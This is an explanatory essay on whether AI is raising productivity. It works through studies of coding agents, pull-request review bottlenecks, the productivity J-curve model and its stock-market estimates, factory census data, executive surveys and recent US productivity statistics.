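| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Adding agents that work unsupervised takes the total gain in commits to about 180 per cent, while the total gain in releases is 30 per cent. These totals are not quite comparable, because the unsupervised agents add 34 percentage points to the gain in commits but cannot publish releases. The release estimates also cover only the minority of developers who had published a release shortly before they adopted the tool. The table avoids the first problem but not the second, and its gains still shrink greatly between commits and releases to users.

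Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the previous stage produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, the next stage produces

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

times as much. Here θ measures how much a small increase in the previous stage's output raises the next stage's output. The other parameter, ρ, depends on how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are θ = 0.75 and ρ = −3, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. Autocomplete raised lines of code to 3.28 times their earlier level. The formula then predicts 1.54 times as many files, against 1.51 in the data, and after four more steps it predicts 9 per cent more releases, against 10 per cent. With these values, even an unlimited supply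 of output from one stage would raise the next by only 59 per cent.

The fit is less impressive than it looks, because Demirer and colleagues chose two parameters to match five results. Several other processes could produce a similar pattern:

- AI tools may write longer code for the same job. This could explain part of the fall from lines to commits, but not the fall from pull requests to releases.
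- The extra code may be worth less. Developers who can write code cheaply may start experiments and side projects that they never meant to release.
- Each release may contain more. A team that publishes once a month can double the number of new features without publishing more often.
- Releases may take longer to respond. The estimated effect on releases built up gradually after adoption, and it may not have finished rising by week 30.

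App stores provide some evidence on the value of new software. Developers released between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps a month before the agents became common, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser also increased, and a long decline in new Android apps ended. But total use of each month's new releases during their first three months did not rise in any of the three stores. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79 to 86 per cent.

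Many of the additional apps may therefore be poor, which would support the idea that AI is producing lower-value code. But even good apps take time to attract users, and people have limited attention. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell these explanations apart. Their data also exclude software that firms write for their own use, which can be useful without appearing in an app store.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

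*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double completed pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2.

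Some of that increase came from changes that affected the whole company. He and colleagues therefore compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change in their coworkers' output over the same months. They mainly estimate that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use reached by April 2026. Two other methods estimate an average effect since adoption and avoid using earlier adopters as comparisons for later ones. These gave gains of only about 14 and 18 per cent, and neither was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

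Review soon became a bottleneck at the company. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as much to review. The company responded by giving much of the work to AI. The share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent, while the share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share with written comments from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Among pull requests that did get such comments, the slowest tenth still took more than about 73 hours from first commit to completion in 2026, compared with 63 hours before the surge.

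In terms of the earlier example, the company shortened another stage by having people do less of it. This is an improvement only if the AI reviewers catch about as many serious faults as human reviewers would. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and after AI-written changes they were no more likely to fix bugs than to add features. These two measures could still miss faults that take months to appear.

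The extra pull requests do not look like padding, since their median size grew from 35 to 61 lines, and features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. But He and colleagues had no records of releases or of what customers received, so they cannot tell whether the value of the company's output doubled. They also regard the company as a favourable case because it did not limit spending on AI tools. Its monthly spending on the coding tool Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months.

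Old code seems to have limited the gains, much as old buildings did with electricity. Developers' output rose 44 per cent in code collections the company had created since 2022 but only 12 per cent in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. The newer collections also use more modern programming languages and tools, so age itself may not explain the difference.

The gain also grew with time. It was about 12 per cent when a developer first used AI, and in a separate month-by-month analysis it reached 1.51 times after three months and 1.99 times after nine. Developers may have been learning to use AI better, but the models were also improving during those months. The researchers tried to separate the two by looking for jumps after major model releases. They found an equally large effect for an invented release date in August 2025, so the method could not isolate the effect of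 better models.

Demirer and colleagues have somewhat better evidence on this question. The gain among the earliest users of Claude Code fell and then levelled off during 2025, but rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November. Early users of autocomplete, whose model stayed the same, saw no such rise. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models explain most of the growth in the gains from agents. Their comparison covers only a short time after the November release, but it suggests that when gains arrive months after adoption, some of the delay may be the wait for a better model rather than a payoff lag.

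A missing ingredient could also shorten the payoff lag if it let AI do the work that now holds up the rest. Unsupervised agents, which can submit pull requests, raised pull requests by 72 per cent but commits by only 34 per cent. If AI could review, test and release software as reliably as people do, a firm would have much less to reorganise. If the ingredient only made coding faster, the team in the first example could never exceed 1.67 times its original output.

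## How does the productivity J-curve work, and how much can it hide?

When the bookkeeping office described earlier reorganised, its measured productivity fell to $90 an hour and then rose to $120 the next year. That is a measured rise of a third, but the real rise was only a fifth, from $100 to $120, because the accounts had understated productivity in the first year.

In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) model these two errors for a whole economy and estimate how large they have been in the United States. They took the name from trade economics after the economist Larry Summers pointed out the similarity. When a currency falls, the country at first pays more for its imports and only later buys fewer of them, so its trade balance worsens before it improves.

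### Two errors with opposite signs

In the model, firms use labour, recorded capital such as machines, and intangible capital that statisticians do not record. They produce ordinary output and more intangible capital, but statisticians count only the ordinary output.

Suppose a company moves its in-person ordering online. Its staff write the software, redesign the work around it and teach customers to use it, and meanwhile they make and sell less. The statistics include all their hours but only part of what they built, so productivity looks lower than it is. Once the system works, the company sells more with the same staff and machines. The statistics contain no asset to explain the increase, so economists who rely on them attribute it to greater efficiency, and productivity growth looks higher than it is.

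When a technology is new, firms own few of these assets and are building them quickly, so the first error is larger. Later, they own many and build fewer, so the second error is larger. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics doesn't require this order, but one would expect it as a new technology spreads.

The J-curve therefore plots the error in official productivity figures. It dips below zero when the figures are too low and rises above zero when they are too high. True productivity could be rising, falling or flat the whole time.

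### The formula

The simplest version comes from the first draft of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018):

true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = Σ (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (gI − gK).

The symbols have the following meanings.

- I is the amount of recorded investment in one type of capital, such as AI equipment, z is its price and Y is recorded output. So zI/Y is the share of output that goes into that type of investment.
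- λ is the value of a unit of this capital once a firm has installed it, including the intangible capital that comes with it. λ/z is then the market value created per dollar of recorded investment, or the multiplier for short. Subtracting 1 leaves the unrecorded part.
- gI is the growth rate of investment and gK the growth rate of the capital stock.
- Σ means that the errors for all types of capital are added together.

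Suppose the multiplier for AI equipment is 5, so every recorded dollar of investment comes with $4 of unrecorded investment. If recorded investment is 2 per cent of output, unrecorded investment is 8 per cent. If investment grows 30 per cent a year and capital grows 15 per cent, official TFP growth is too low by 8 per cent of the 15-point gap, or 1.2 points. An official figure of 1 per cent would then mean true growth of 2.2 per cent. If investment growth later drops to 5 per cent while capital still grows 15 per cent, the official figures overstate TFP growth by 0.8 points.

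The second result holds even though firms are still investing more than they did the year before. Leaving the same amount of investment out of the data each year lowers the level of recorded output but not its growth, just as bathroom scales that read two kilos light still show correctly how much weight someone has gained. Unrecorded investment holds down measured growth only while it is growing fast. Meanwhile, the assets that firms have already built keep adding to recorded output. Growth therefore stays hidden year after year only if firms keep raising their investment faster than their capital grows.

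The answer also depends on what gK measures. The draft uses it in one place for the growth of all capital and in another for the growth of the new technology's own stock. The example above uses the second meaning. If it used the whole economy's capital, growing at perhaps 3 per cent a year, the understatement in the fast years would be 2.2 points instead of 1.2, and the slow years would have an understatement of about 0.2 points instead of an overstatement.

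The revised paper has a slightly different formula:

true TFP growth = (1 − η) × measured TFP growth + η × (gI − gK),

where η is unrecorded investment as a share of all output, recorded and unrecorded. In the example η is 8/108, or 7.4 per cent. If measured growth is 1 per cent, the official figures understate growth by 1.0 points in the fast years and overstate it by 0.8 in the slow ones. The simple version is close enough for rough work, although the revision mattered for the headline results. The first draft put American TFP at the end of 2017 at 22 per cent above the official level, and the revised paper puts it at 15.9 per cent.

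### Inferring unrecorded investment from share prices

Both formulas require the multiplier, which no statistical office publishes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from companies' stock market values. Investors pay for whatever they expect to earn a company money, including trained staff and good processes that don't appear in its accounts. If companies with an extra $1 million of computers are typically worth $5 million more, the method treats the other $4 million as intangible capital that accompanies the computers.

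Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared companies' market value with their assets, including accumulated research and development (R&D), using about 268,000 yearly observations of listed American companies from 1962 to 2017. A dollar of ordinary assets was associated with about a dollar of market value, as expected if investors price companies sensibly. For accumulated R&D, the figure was $2.16 to $2.84 per dollar. It fell to $1.51–$1.95 when they separately accounted for past spending on sales and administration, which also builds lasting assets.

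The J-curve estimates lacked comparable company data on computers and software, the assets that turn out to matter most, so they use an assumed multiplier of 10. This is a little below the multiplier of about 12 that Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang estimated in 2002. That estimate has a standard error of about 4, so its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 4 to 20. The error in measured growth is proportional to the multiplier minus 1, so the top of this range implies about six times as much unrecorded investment as the bottom.

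Monopoly profits are probably a bigger problem than sampling error. A company can be worth more than its recorded assets because it has a monopoly and investors expect high profits from it. Nobody had to give up any output to create those profits, so they aren't unmeasured investment. The model excludes this possibility by assuming perfect competition. Suppose that, in the example with a multiplier of 5, half of the extra $4 is expected monopoly profit. The correct multiplier is then 3, and the hidden growth falls from 1.2 to 0.6 points.

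Share prices can also be wrong. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' year-by-year estimates of the R&D multiplier varied widely. Trained staff and redesigned processes don't vanish when the market falls and reappear when it recovers, so part of that variation probably reflects investors' moods. Well-managed companies may also buy more computers and be worth more for other reasons. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they only need a price for the assets, not an explanation of what causes market value. That defence works only if the extra value belongs to assets that somebody spent resources to build.

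The method can also underestimate intangible investment. It misses investment that is uncorrelated with recorded investment, such as a reorganisation at a company that bought no new equipment, and assets that a whole industry or a government builds, such as common technical standards. But for AI, overestimation from monopoly profits and high share prices is the more serious worry, because much of the value of AI companies depends on profits they have yet to earn.

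### What the estimates show for computers and software

With a multiplier of 10, true American TFP was 11.3 per cent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above it at the end of 2017. By this estimate, American firms had built trillions of dollars of intangible capital that the national accounts left out.

Most of the adjustment comes from software, which raises the level of TFP by 12.4 per cent at the start of 2017. Computer hardware adds 3.2 per cent. R&D lowers the level by 1.6 per cent, although companies spend heavily on it and its multiplier is well above 1. The two errors nearly cancel when spending grows at a fairly steady rate, as R&D spending has for decades, so a technology can need a lot of unrecorded investment without producing a J-curve.

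These levels depend on the multiplier that Brynjolfsson and colleagues assumed. By the simple formula, a multiplier of 5 would cut the 15.9 per cent to about 7 per cent, and a multiplier of 2 would cut it to less than 2 per cent.

The 15.9 per cent gap does not explain the weak productivity growth that followed the computer boom, as the yearly growth rates show.

| Period | Official TFP growth | Adjusted TFP growth | Understatement |
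|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2004 | 1.63% a year | 2.20% a year | 0.57 points |
| 2005–2017 | 0.40% a year | 0.71% a year | 0.31 points |
| Slowdown between the periods | 1.23 points | 1.49 points | |

The official figures missed more growth before 2005 than after it, so correcting them makes the slowdown larger, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues note. They add that the result would change if each dollar of recorded investment had come with more unrecorded investment after 2005, but they have no direct evidence that it did.

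The estimates also give little support to the idea that unrecorded investment explains the poor productivity figures behind Solow's paradox. Solow made his remark in 1987, but the corrected and official series diverge noticeably only in the 1990s. The largest understatement from software, about 1.25 points a year averaged over three years, came at the end of that decade, during a boom. The J-curve may help explain a different puzzle, the slight slowdown of TFP growth outside the ICT industry in the late 1990s, since firms were probably building many unrecorded assets at the time.

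So we can't infer from weak productivity figures that a lot of investment is going unmeasured. In the best-studied case, the official figures understated growth the most in the years when measured growth was strongest.

### Is the J-curve mainly American?

*The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective* (Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues, spring 2026) applies the revised method to listed firms in France, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States from 2006 to 2020. It estimates a software multiplier from its own data instead of assuming one, and adds organisational capital, which it builds up from part of each firm's spending on sales and administration.

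In the United States, software alone led official figures to understate TFP growth by up to 1.4 percentage points a year. For software, R&D and organisational capital together, the understatement reached 1.6 points in 2019. The software error was much smaller in Germany and Britain, where it stayed below 0.4 points for most of the period, and the Japanese curve was nearly flat. Britain came closest to a complete J, because organisational capital led official figures to understate its growth by up to 0.8 points and then to overstate it after 2018.

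All five countries had a productivity slowdown in the 2010s, and firms in all of them could buy much the same software. If unrecorded investment were the main reason for the slowdown, the other four should show large errors too. Bounfour and colleagues suggest that European and Japanese firms used software developed in America and were reluctant to reorganise. That may be right, but the stock-market method would give the same pattern if investors valued American companies more highly for other reasons.

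Some of the study's choices also make its estimates less reliable. Bounfour and colleagues estimated each firm's software by multiplying its total assets by the average share of software in its industry. A firm that used twice as much software as a rival of the same size would get nearly the same figure. When a country's multiplier was below 1, they treated it as an anomaly and used the figure for all five countries instead. Replacing just the low estimates can only raise the results, although they report that setting those multipliers to 1 did not change their conclusions.

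The American estimates don't agree well with each other either. Bounfour and colleagues note that their peak of 1.4 points for software is twice the highest figure Brynjolfsson and colleagues found for the years after 2006. Syverson (2022) thought the first half of software's J-curve might already be over, whereas Bounfour and colleagues find that official figures still greatly understated growth in 2019. They see the recent improvement in American productivity as consistent with their results, but their data end in 2020, so they cannot show whether today's AI has started a new J-curve.

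### The first calculation for AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues made a rough calculation of how much unrecorded AI investment it would take to account for the slowdown in American output growth. Output grew 2.72 per cent a year from 2000 to 2007 but only 2.17 per cent a year from 2010 to 2017. The difference of 0.55 percentage points was worth $107 billion in an economy of $19.5 trillion. Companies recorded between $26 billion and $39 billion of AI investment in 2016, so unrecorded AI investment would have had to be between 2.7 and 4.1 times the recorded amount to fill the gap.

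They called this "not implausible", since the multiplier for computers implied a much higher ratio. They also admitted that AI investment had been several times smaller a few years earlier, so it could not explain much of the slowdown before 2017. Overall, they concluded that the effects of AI were small but growing.

Even that may be too generous, because the calculation compares a level with a growth rate. Unrecorded investment of $107 billion would make recorded output 0.55 per cent too low in 2017, but it would lower recorded growth that year by 0.55 points only if there had been almost none in 2016. To lower recorded growth by 0.55 points in each of seven years, unrecorded investment would have to rise by about $107 billion every year, reaching roughly $750 billion by the end. That is 19 to 29 times recorded AI investment, well above the ratio for computers.

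### How much growth could AI investment hide now?

The same reasoning gives a simple upper limit. In the formula, investment multiplied by its growth rate is just the increase in investment over the year. Subtracting the growth of capital only makes the error smaller. So the growth hidden in a year cannot exceed

(λ/z − 1) × (increase in recorded AI investment ÷ output).

AI investment was $26 billion to $39 billion, or 0.13 to 0.20 per cent of American output. It had quadrupled since 2013, rising by an average of about $6.5 billion to $10 billion a year. That increase could have hidden at most 0.3 to 0.45 percentage points of growth a year with a multiplier of 10, or 0.13 to 0.2 points with a multiplier of 5. These limits are probably too high because they count all the investment as American.

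AI investment has grown greatly since then. The next table shows the limit for a $30 trillion economy, about the size of the US economy today. The increases in investment are hypothetical.

| Increase in recorded AI investment over the year | Multiplier of 2 | Multiplier of 5 | Multiplier of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.03 points | 0.13 points | 0.3 points |
| $50 billion | 0.17 points | 0.67 points | 1.5 points |
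| $100 billion | 0.33 points | 1.3 points | 3 points |

Applying this table to the cost of new data centres would overstate the missing growth, suggesting a gap of several points. Statisticians already count the buildings, chips and cooling equipment as investment in the year a company installs them, so this spending is not missing from the data. A multiplier of 10 would add $9 of unrecorded investment for each of those dollars, which assumes that every new data centre immediately sets off a reorganisation worth nine times its cost. The multiplier for computers comes from companies that mostly used the computers they bought. A company that rents out computing power has some unrecorded assets, such as its engineers' experience, but most of the reorganising has to happen at its customers.

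Customers pose the opposite problem, because many record no AI investment. Bounfour and colleagues note that firms often pay for AI by subscription and count the cost as an ordinary expense. The software company that spent $856 a month per developer on a coding tool would normally do the same, and the hours its staff spent changing how they review code would appear as wages. If an adopter's recorded investment is zero, the formula gives zero however much the firm is reorganising. Bounfour and colleagues tried to allow for subscriptions by treating 3 per cent of sales and administration costs as spending on software services, a percentage they took from a Japanese survey and applied to all five countries.

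A limit based on working time avoids this problem, because reorganising takes workers' time. If unrecorded investment is worth roughly what it costs, as in the model, one percentage point of growth is hidden only when firms divert an extra 1 per cent of the economy's resources into that investment. Spread over all workers, that is about 24 minutes each in a 40-hour week. If only a fifth of workers are at firms reorganising around AI, it is two hours each.

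Those workers could plausibly spend two hours a week on this for a year. But hiding another percentage point of growth the next year would take four hours a week, and by the fifth year it would take ten, a quarter of their working time. Spreading the work across more firms would reduce the hours per worker, but the total would still have to rise by 1 per cent of the economy's resources every year. If the increase stopped, measured growth would soon recover even though the work continued.

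So AI reorganisation could plausibly be hiding a few tenths of a point of growth a year, and perhaps a full point for a short time. The largest estimates for earlier software, 1.25 points in the late 1990s and 1.4 in the 2010s, depend on the stock-market method and are probably too high if monopoly profits matter much. Hiding three points a year for several years would require such a large change in how people spend their working days that managers and staff would notice it long before economists had to infer it from share prices.

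### Unrecorded investment without a jump

The J-curve can hide a large increase in output only if firms put most of the increase into unrecorded work. Suppose a new technology let firms produce 5 per cent more within a year. If they sold the extra output, it would appear in the figures. The gain would stay out of the figures only if firms spent nearly all the time saved on redesigning processes and training staff. A modest gain could go unrecorded this way, especially in the first year or two, but a very large one probably could not.

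During a diffusion lag, the extra output doesn't yet exist, so the official figures are correct without it. Someone who instead explains flat productivity by the J-curve is claiming that firms are already doing a great deal of unrecorded work, and should be able to say where that work is being done.

Evidence of such work would not show that a jump had happened either. Firms may reorganise because AI has suddenly improved, because it has been improving steadily, or because their managers expect an improvement that never comes. The early part of the J-curve can look the same in all three cases. In the worked example, the 1.2 points of hidden growth consist of training, redesign and similar work done to prepare for using AI. The formula counts this work as output if share prices are high at the time, even if the investment later proves to be a mistake. Some firms that adopt AI do show a dip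 in productivity, but a dip alone does not show whether the investment was sound or wasted.

Later in the curve, measured growth can mislead in the other direction, because it may rise without any recent improvement in AI, as it did in the bookkeeping office.

The stock-market method has a further problem when it is used to test whether a missing-piece forecast is true. Investors who believe the forecast will pay more for companies that invest in AI, which raises the estimated multiplier and therefore the estimate of how much growth the official figures have missed. That missed growth would then seem to explain weak productivity, but part of the estimate would come from investors' belief in the forecast.

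## What do firms and national statistics show about AI so far?

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that American factories that used more AI in 2021 were slightly less productive than similar factories that used less. But manufacturers that had adopted AI by 2017 and were still in business in 2021 grew faster over those four years than other manufacturers. Together, these findings look like a J-curve inside individual firms. The surveys predate ChatGPT, so they mostly cover older kinds of AI, such as machine vision and forecasting software. Executives whose firms use today's AI report only small effects on productivity, and economists disagree about whether AI has contributed to the recent rise in American productivity growth.

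### A dip and a recovery in American factories

McElheran and colleagues worked with the US Census Bureau, which asked plant managers in 2021 how they used AI. The questions covered six activities, including quality control, equipment maintenance and sales forecasting, and technologies such as speech recognition and AI-enabled robots. About 23 per cent of plants used some AI, but the average intensity of use was about 8 per cent. The researchers combined the answers into an index and compared plants one standard deviation apart on it, which is roughly the gap between an average plant and a fairly heavy user.

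The simplest comparison, which allows for differences in size, industry, equipment, other software and management, shows 1.33 per cent lower TFP at plants that used more AI. Any loss is surprising, because well-run plants are usually quick to adopt new technology, which should have made AI look better than it was.

McElheran and colleagues also track about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017, assuming that almost none used AI in 2012. The same difference in AI use was associated with a productivity loss of about 2 per cent. Because this method compares each firm with its own past, permanent differences in quality between firms cannot explain the result.

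A third method gives a loss of 44 per cent, which is not a reliable guide to the typical loss. McElheran and colleagues compared plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle with plants whose managers did not. The second group used about 8 per cent more AI. The method assumes that AI expertise affects productivity only by leading a plant to use AI, so that AI use explains any difference in productivity between the groups. It then divides that difference by the difference in AI use. Because the latter is small, even a slight flaw in the assumption would produce a large error.

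McElheran and colleagues checked the assumption on plants where expertise did not lead to more AI use, such as workshops that make one-off products. Expertise made no clear difference to productivity there, which is consistent with the assumption. Even so, they apply the 44 per cent figure only to the roughly 3 per cent of plants that used AI because they had the expertise. Those plants kept less of their information in digital form than most, so they were badly prepared for AI.

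The same method suggests that rebuilding production lines contributed to the losses. Plants that used more AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and employed fewer workers, as one would expect during such a rebuild. Plants at least 25 years old had the largest losses, and roughly half of that loss appears to have come from dropping management practices that had worked well. For example, fewer front-line workers reviewed performance figures or knew the production targets.

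McElheran and colleagues attribute the dip mainly to real disruption and only partly to mismeasurement. For example, an old plant that abandons a good routine loses intangible capital, and correcting the statistics would not restore its output.

The youngest firms may have had no productivity dip. In the 2012–17 comparison, AI use was associated with higher productivity among these firms and lower productivity among older ones, much as new French cotton mills outperformed old ones. Firms trying to enter new markets also lost less productivity than others.

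Records of the same firms from 2017 to 2021 show the recovery. Heavier early use of AI was associated with 0.8 per cent growth in employment over the four years, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell 1.5 per cent. Among younger plants, AI use one standard deviation higher was associated with about 2 per cent more growth in labour productivity.

These figures cover only firms that survived, so if AI adoption drove some firms out of business, the comparison makes adoption look better than it was. McElheran and colleagues also don't know what year each firm adopted AI, so they can't say how long the dip lasted. The results are consistent with AI that controls machinery taking several years to produce benefits. Adopting a chatbot doesn't require rebuilding a production line, so the dip could be smaller and shorter.

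### What executives report about today's AI

For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026. They recruited the executives through central banks and a university, and did not pay the American and British participants, which helps keep out people posing as executives. The survey asked how AI had affected sales per employee over the previous three years and how the executives expected it to affect sales per employee over the next three.

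| Country | Firms using AI | Executives who report no productivity effect so far | Average gain expected over the next three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 78% | 91% | 2.3% |
| United Kingdom | 71% | 89% | 1.9% |
| Germany | 65% | 91% | 0.9% |
| Australia | 59% | 79% | 0.9% |
| All four | 69% | 89% | 1.4% |

The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28 per cent did not use it at all. A tool that most managers barely use is unlikely to have transformed their firms already. Australia has the lowest use of AI but the highest share of executives reporting an effect, so executives' answers may depend on more than how much their firms use it.

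To calculate an average, Yotzov and colleagues counted any gain below 5 per cent as 2.5 per cent and any larger gain as 7.5 per cent. On this basis, AI had raised productivity by 0.29 per cent in three years, or about 0.1 percentage points a year. This method would miss a jump at a few firms. If one firm in a hundred had doubled its sales per employee, the true average would be nearly a full percentage point higher, but they would still have counted that firm's gain as 7.5 per cent.

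Executives may also overlook small gains, so "no effect" in this survey is best understood as no effect large enough for them to notice. A firm's sales per employee can easily change by several per cent in a year because of prices, competitors or a lost contract, and few managers could pick out a 1 per cent contribution from AI.

The expected productivity gain of 1.4 per cent is about five times the reported one. A gap like this would appear if firms were near the bottom of a J-curve, but also if optimistic news about AI had influenced managers. Yotzov and colleagues point out that their respondents have predicted their own firms' sales and employment well a year ahead. But those predictions draw on long experience of ordinary business, and no executive has that much experience with AI. Even over the next three years, 60 per cent of respondents expect AI to have no effect on productivity.

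*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), another survey, of nearly 750 corporate executives, found somewhat better results. The executives reported that AI had raised productivity, although the measured gains were smaller than the ones they perceived. The gains seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. In a later summary, Baslandze and colleagues describe adoption by American firms as widespread but shallow.

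Some of the benefit a firm gets from AI may come from winning customers from rivals. A law firm that uses AI to answer clients faster may take business from another firm. Its productivity rises and the rival's falls, so national productivity hardly changes. Gains at individual firms can therefore overstate the gain to the economy.

Companies' public claims are less informative than either survey. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that firms increasingly mention AI when discussing productivity on investor calls, but executives have a reason to make an expensive investment sound successful. In *Where is AI showing up in the productivity data?*, the journalist Soumaya Keynes cites corporate examples collected by Goldman Sachs, which show an average gain of 32 per cent, but she compares such stories to parents boasting about their children.

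### Did a harvest begin in 2025?

In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the J-curve model, argued in the *Financial Times* that the payoff from AI was now visible. He estimated that American productivity had grown about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly twice the 1.4 per cent average of the previous decade (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). He wrote that the economy was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase".

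He noted that government statisticians had just cut their estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while forecasters expected output to have grown at an annual rate of 3.7 per cent in the fourth quarter. If output grows quickly while employment barely changes, he argued, productivity must be rising.

Brynjolfsson cautioned that confirming a trend would take several more periods of sustained growth. He also has a financial interest in the question, because he co-founded Workhelix, a company that helps businesses adopt AI (The Decoder, *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*). That is a good reason to check his numbers, most of which come from public statistics.

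The growth forecast was too high. Fourth-quarter growth was 1.4 per cent in the first official estimate, partly because of a government shutdown. That annual rate is 2.3 points below the forecast, which takes about 0.6 points off output growth over four quarters. Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)* cites an estimate, based on those figures, that productivity grew about 1.9 per cent in 2025, slightly below the long-run average of about 2 per cent.

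Later figures have been better than that, but they don't show productivity growth speeding up. Productivity grew about 2.5 per cent over the four quarters to early 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* puts growth at 2.1 per cent for the year to the third quarter of 2026. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), drawing on the same release, reports that productivity has grown 2.2 per cent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent a year from 2007 to 2019. Growth in the latest year was therefore about the same as the average since the end of 2019, almost three years before ChatGPT was released.

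The 3.6 per cent in *The Tribune*'s headline is one quarter's growth expressed as an annual rate. Such figures are unreliable. In the same release, the Bureau revised second-quarter growth from 1.4 to 2.1 per cent.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, US Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also conclude that the recent pickup in productivity growth probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI, and that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far. They still think large and lasting effects are likely. They finished most of their analysis in June 2026, so it could not cover any gains from the latest systems.

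Other changes could have raised measured productivity without making anyone better at their job. *Mint* suggests that tighter immigration policy removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is relatively low. Suppose 90 workers produce $100 an hour each and 10 produce $40, for an average of $94. If five of the less productive workers leave, the average rises by 3 per cent to about $96.80, although each remaining worker produces the same amount as before.

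Building data centres adds to output whether or not anyone later makes good use of them, so growth from AI investment is separate from any gain that customers get from using AI. The Harvard economist Jason Furman, quoted in *Mint*, estimates that data centres and related investment accounted for about 90 per cent of American output growth in the first half of 2025. But his estimate does not subtract imported equipment such as chips. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) finds that imports of computers and parts cancelled much of the boost in some quarters. AI spending has therefore added to growth, but by less than Furman's figure suggests.

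### What is left after adjusting for busier workers?

Suppose a restaurant serves 100 meals an evening in a quiet month and 110 in a busy one, with the same staff, hours and ovens. Its output has risen 10 per cent with no increase in recorded labour or capital, so its TFP has risen by the same amount. The waiters are spending less time waiting for customers, but nobody has found a better way to cook or serve.

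Economists call this a rise in utilization, meaning how intensively a business uses the workers and equipment it already has. To see whether a business has really become more efficient, they subtract it:

utilization-adjusted TFP growth = TFP growth − growth in utilization.

In the restaurant example, the adjusted figure is zero. Nobody can directly measure how hard a whole country is working, so the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimates it, mainly from changes in hours per worker. Busy firms tend to both lengthen shifts and work people harder, so longer hours are a reasonable sign of greater effort.

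*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, by Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports productivity growth of only 0.07 per cent over the four quarters to early 2026, adjusted for how hard people and equipment were worked. Labour productivity grew about 2.5 per cent over the same period. Luck concludes that almost nothing remains of the boom after the adjustment.

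This comparison exaggerates the role of utilization, because TFP also excludes gains from new equipment. If the capital stock grew 3 per cent while hours stayed flat, the extra equipment would account for about 1 of the 2.5 points, and utilization and changes in workers' skills would account for the rest. Data centres and chips are also capital, so TFP could exclude some of AI's contribution.

One year of adjusted TFP is also an unreliable guide. Fortune (2026), citing San Francisco Fed data, reported that TFP growth has averaged 1.11 per cent a year since ChatGPT's launch in 2022, compared with a historical average of 1.23 per cent. Productivity growth over this longer period looks ordinary.

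Unrecorded investment could make the true figure higher than 0.07 per cent, but probably not high enough to count as a boom. The working-time limit in the J-curve discussion showed that reorganisation around AI might plausibly leave a full percentage point of growth unrecorded for a short time. Adding that point would raise the figure only to about 1.1 per cent, roughly the normal rate.

Luck thinks the main cause of the rise in labour productivity is the end of labour hoarding. Many firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover, and later let their workforce shrink or stopped hiring. Labour input has grown about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly than in 2013–19, while output has grown about as fast as it did then. During the computer boom of 1995–2000, by contrast, output growth rose from about 3 to 5 per cent a year.

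That difference is suggestive, but AI could also let firms produce the same output with fewer people, and Luck accepts that falling hours are compatible with new technology. But he also finds that capital input has been growing more slowly than before, which is odd if firms are replacing workers with new technology, and that the pattern across industries fits labour hoarding better than it fits AI.

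### Are the industries that use AI most doing better?

Luck compared industries using six measures of their exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None of the six predicted where growth in hours worked slowed most after 2022, or where productivity growth sped up most by 2024. Labour hoarding did predict the slowdown in hours, even after he controlled for the AI measures. His detailed productivity data end in 2024, so they miss any later effects of AI agents.

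Soto and colleagues sorted industries into groups with high, medium and low exposure to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the high-exposure group, which includes information, finance, and professional and business services. But each group's growth has stayed fairly close to its earlier pattern, so this lead is not evidence that AI has helped. Soto and colleagues suggest watching for a wider gap between the groups as an early sign of AI's effects.

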